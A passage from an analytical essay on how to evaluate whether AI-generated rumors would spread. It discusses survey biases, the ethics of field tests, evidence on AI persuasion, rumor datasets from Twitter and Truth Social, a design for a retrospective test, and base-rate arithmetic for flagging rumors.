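The faults above mostly make a rating too high, but calm participants could make it too low. According to rumor theory, people pass on more rumors, and perhaps check them less, when they are anxious. Answers to a questionnaire filled in on a quiet evening are therefore weak evidence of how people would behave while their town waits to hear whether the water has made children ill.

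Residents with a live grievance are already somewhat worried, which is another reason to prefer them to a panel. Evaluators can also ask how anxious they are and run the survey while events are still unfolding. It is unclear how much this would change the ranking of rumors. The meningitis and sniper studies found that people were fairly careful about the claims that frightened them most, so greater anxiety would not necessarily favor the most frightening text. Evaluators also cannot assume that this error cancels the others, because nobody has measured all of them in one population.

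### Why nobody can run the most realistic test

Researchers could avoid nearly all these faults by releasing false rumors in real towns without telling anyone and counting how many people repeated them. A model would write some of the rumors and a person would write the others, and some towns would receive none. Schachter and Burdick did something similar in a single school in the 1950s.

Residents would not have agreed to take part, and debriefing could not reach everyone who heard the rumor from a neighbor. If the rumor accused the head of the water company, it would harm someone who was never a participant. To test the role of anxiety, the researchers would have to spread the rumor while the town was frightened. The most informative result would also be the most damaging, because the harm would grow with the rumor's success.

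Many researchers therefore measure something else. FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tests whether models attempt harmful persuasion, with no human target, partly to avoid ethical dilemmas. Velez and colleagues could study covert persuasion because participants had consented to the possibility and the subject was an ordinary policy debate.

Simulated social media is a compromise between collecting ratings and tracking real spread. *Beyond the "Truth"* (Casanova and Alvarez, 2026) cites an online experiment with 2,430 people in which a brief lesson about manipulation halved the number of "likes" and "loves" that participants gave to misinformation. The experiment was designed mostly to test such lessons as a defense, but it shows that researchers can observe reactions to a post without asking anyone how plausible it is. Participants still know that they are in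 a study, however, and what they share there won't affect their reputation among their neighbors.

### Persuasive ability and influence

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that models persuade people in experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He also thinks the typical experimental effect is modest, comparing a shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

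Tadepalli argues that if models were as influential as the experiments suggest, the effects should already be visible. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements may also be cheaper without being more persuasive. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first disclosure of covert operations, in which none of the five rose above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, although several later operations did, as described earlier.

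The strongest reply to Simon is that a rumor about a live grievance doesn't need to create attention, because residents are already discussing the water and will spread a story for free if they like it. Simon's article also deals with persuasion by reasons that people can inspect, which he distinguishes from deception. A false report of a hidden safety test may not need to change anyone's view, because it gives people who already distrust the company something new to be angry about.

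Simon himself cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that also supports this reply. It puts the cost of persuading one voter with a model at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. Scarce attention makes persuasion more expensive, but on this estimate using a model is still cheaper. A rumor can also do damage without moving average opinion. If 30 people in a town of 20,000 believe that a particular engineer poisoned the water, a survey will barely register it, but the engineer may be in danger.

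The reply also has a weakness, because people can care about a subject without paying attention to a particular account that posts about it. The operations that exploited electricity prices in Kenya and the United States chose subjects people cared about and still reached almost nobody. Simon's argument therefore seems right about an outsider who has only a model and some new accounts, but it is much less reassuring about an operator who already has an audience, or who has one resident willing to start the story.

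### What happened to real rumors

Records of real falsehoods avoid the artificial conditions of a survey. *What's the harm?* (2026), an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. But that share depends partly on what the charity's staff choose to check, and it doesn't measure how much harm the content does.

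In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 items that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The items included videos, fabricated audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. The researchers judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading. Using a model of harm developed at Westminster, they found that 46 of the 112 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, such as vigilante violence, financial scams or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential.

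The researchers rated each item's potential harm, so an item could be among the 46 without anyone having acted on it. The 41 percent figure describes only this sample, which Full Fact presents as a snapshot. Because the items had already attracted notice, the study can't show which features distinguish falsehoods that reach a large audience from those that don't. It does show that, at least in the researchers' judgment, an item can be AI-made and false without being dangerous.

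#### Twitter in 2022

Rumor datasets record what people actually shared. For ten weeks around the 2022 midterms, 15 students working with Schafer and colleagues searched Twitter every day for possible election rumors. Other researchers then investigated each lead and collected the related posts. Their dataset covers 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumors and 1.81 million posts.

The ten largest rumors make up only 7 percent of the rumors but about 45 percent of the posts. The largest, about Arizona's malfunctioning voting machines, has 224,384 posts. Arizona was the focus of 42 percent of all posts. Its close elections, its earlier disputes and a candidate for governor who promoted claims of fraud probably all contributed to that share, and none of these is a feature of a rumor's wording.

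#### Truth Social in 2024

Casanova and Alvarez collected nearly 15 million Truth Social posts, mostly from the autumn of 2024, by about 190,000 users. The platform is popular with supporters of Donald Trump. The researchers used a series of automatic filters to find posts that contradicted official facts about elections. About one post in 150 did so, counting reposts, and 27 percent of active users posted or reposted at least one. Rumors had 9.3 reposts for every original post, compared with 0.23 for posts in general.

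The filters flagged 29 of the roughly 11,000 posts by Trump that the researchers collected. Measured by adding up the followers of the author and of everyone who reposted, those 29 had nearly twice the potential reach of the next-highest user's rumors. After Trump posted a false claim about Arizona's voters on September 17, posts about the same type of rumor rose by 60 percent over the next week. Interest was already rising as the election approached, so the claim may not have caused all of the increase. Plausibility ratings don't account for the author's reach, so Trump's text would get the same score if a user with ten followers had written it.

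Casanova and Alvarez also report that the more often users had seen a rumor, the more likely they were to have shared it. They interpret this as evidence that each exposure makes sharing more likely. Their graph doesn't establish that, because it shows the percentage of users who had shared the rumor by their first, second or tenth exposure. If every exposure carried the same 2 percent chance of sharing, 2 percent of users would have shared the rumor after one exposure and about 18 percent after ten, so the line would rise even if repetition didn't make later exposures more persuasive. Users who see a rumor often also tend to follow the people who spread it, and may have been more willing to share it from the start.

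### A retrospective test

Since nobody can ethically release new rumors, evaluators can test a scoring method on old ones. They would collect past rumors that spread and similar ones that didn't, have people or a model score them without knowing the outcome, and check whether the rumors that spread got higher scores. Scoring blind avoids the hindsight that weakens the Seattle example.

For a town like Eastmere, the test could work as follows:

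1. Decide in advance what counts as spreading, for example 1,000 people repeating the claim within a week.
2. Match each rumor that spread with one that died, on the same subject, in the same area and month, and first posted by an account of similar size.
3. Remove names, dates and share counts, and drop any rumor that the scorers recognize. A judge model should score only rumors from after its training cutoff.
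4. Record all the scores before anyone looks up the outcomes.
5. Count the pairs in which the rumor that spread has the higher score.

Guessing would be right in about half the pairs. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a score that was right in 62 pairs would probably be better than chance, but not by much. Evaluators could run the same test on several scores, including a simple one such as text length, to see whether an elaborate rating adds anything.

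Rumors that failed to spread are hard to find. Very low spread on Twitter was one of the two most common reasons Schafer and colleagues discarded a lead. The discarded leads would be valuable for this test, if the team kept them. But even these leads had attracted enough notice for a student to find them, and a rumor told only to a neighbor who forgot it leaves no record. In the meantime, evaluators could compare the largest of the 135 rumors with the smallest, which is a weaker test because all of them spread to some extent.

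Matching also limits what a good result would mean. Comparing accounts of similar size removes the advantage of a famous source, so the test isolates the effect of the text. If the source matters much more than the text, a score could do well on these pairs and still be nearly useless for predicting which rumors will spread in a real town. The old rumors are also mostly human-written, so evaluators would have to assume that the score works equally well on a model's writing.

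### When few rumors spread

Even a score that passes such a test will be wrong most of the time if successful rumors are rare. Suppose 1 rumor in 200 spreads. A score flags 80 percent of the rumors that will spread, and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that won't. Applied to 10,000 rumors, it gives these results:

| | Will spread | Will not spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
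| Not flagged | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 1,035 flagged rumors will spread, so a flag is right about 4 percent of the time. A flagged rumor is still nearly eight times as likely to spread as a typical one, so a fact-checker with little time could use the score to decide what to look at first. But the score can't justify calling any particular rumor dangerous. For half of the flags to be right, the score would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.4 percent of the rumors that won't spread.

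This problem doesn't show up in the retrospective test because the sample was designed so that half of its rumors had spread. In such a sample, 80 of every 100 rumors that spread would be flagged, along with 10 of every 100 that did not, so 89 percent of the flags would be correct. That figure applies only to the sample. Correcting it for the town would require knowing what share of rumors there spread in the first place, and the figure of 1 in 200 is only an assumption.

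The Truth Social study shows how easily the two kinds of error get confused. To check their filters, Casanova and Alvarez had a person read 250 posts that the filters labeled as rumors and 250 that they did not. Of the 250 labeled as rumors, 27 were not rumors. The researchers call this 10.8 percent a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged posts that were wrongly flagged, so they are right to conclude that about 89 percent of the flags were correct. A false positive rate of 10.8 percent would mean that the filters flagged 10.8 percent of all posts that weren't rumors, and then only about 6 percent of the flags would have been correct.

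The reader found no rumors in the sample of 250 unflagged posts, and the study describes this as perfect detection. But a sample of that size can't rule out that 1.2 percent of all unflagged posts were rumors. That would be about 177,000 rumors across the platform, more than the filters found.

Models are also hard to compare when few rumors spread. Suppose 1 in 200 of one model's rumors would spread and 1 in 100 of another's, making the second model twice as dangerous by this measure. The score above would flag 10.35 percent of the first model's rumors and 10.7 percent of the second's. An evaluator would need about 120,000 rumors from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.
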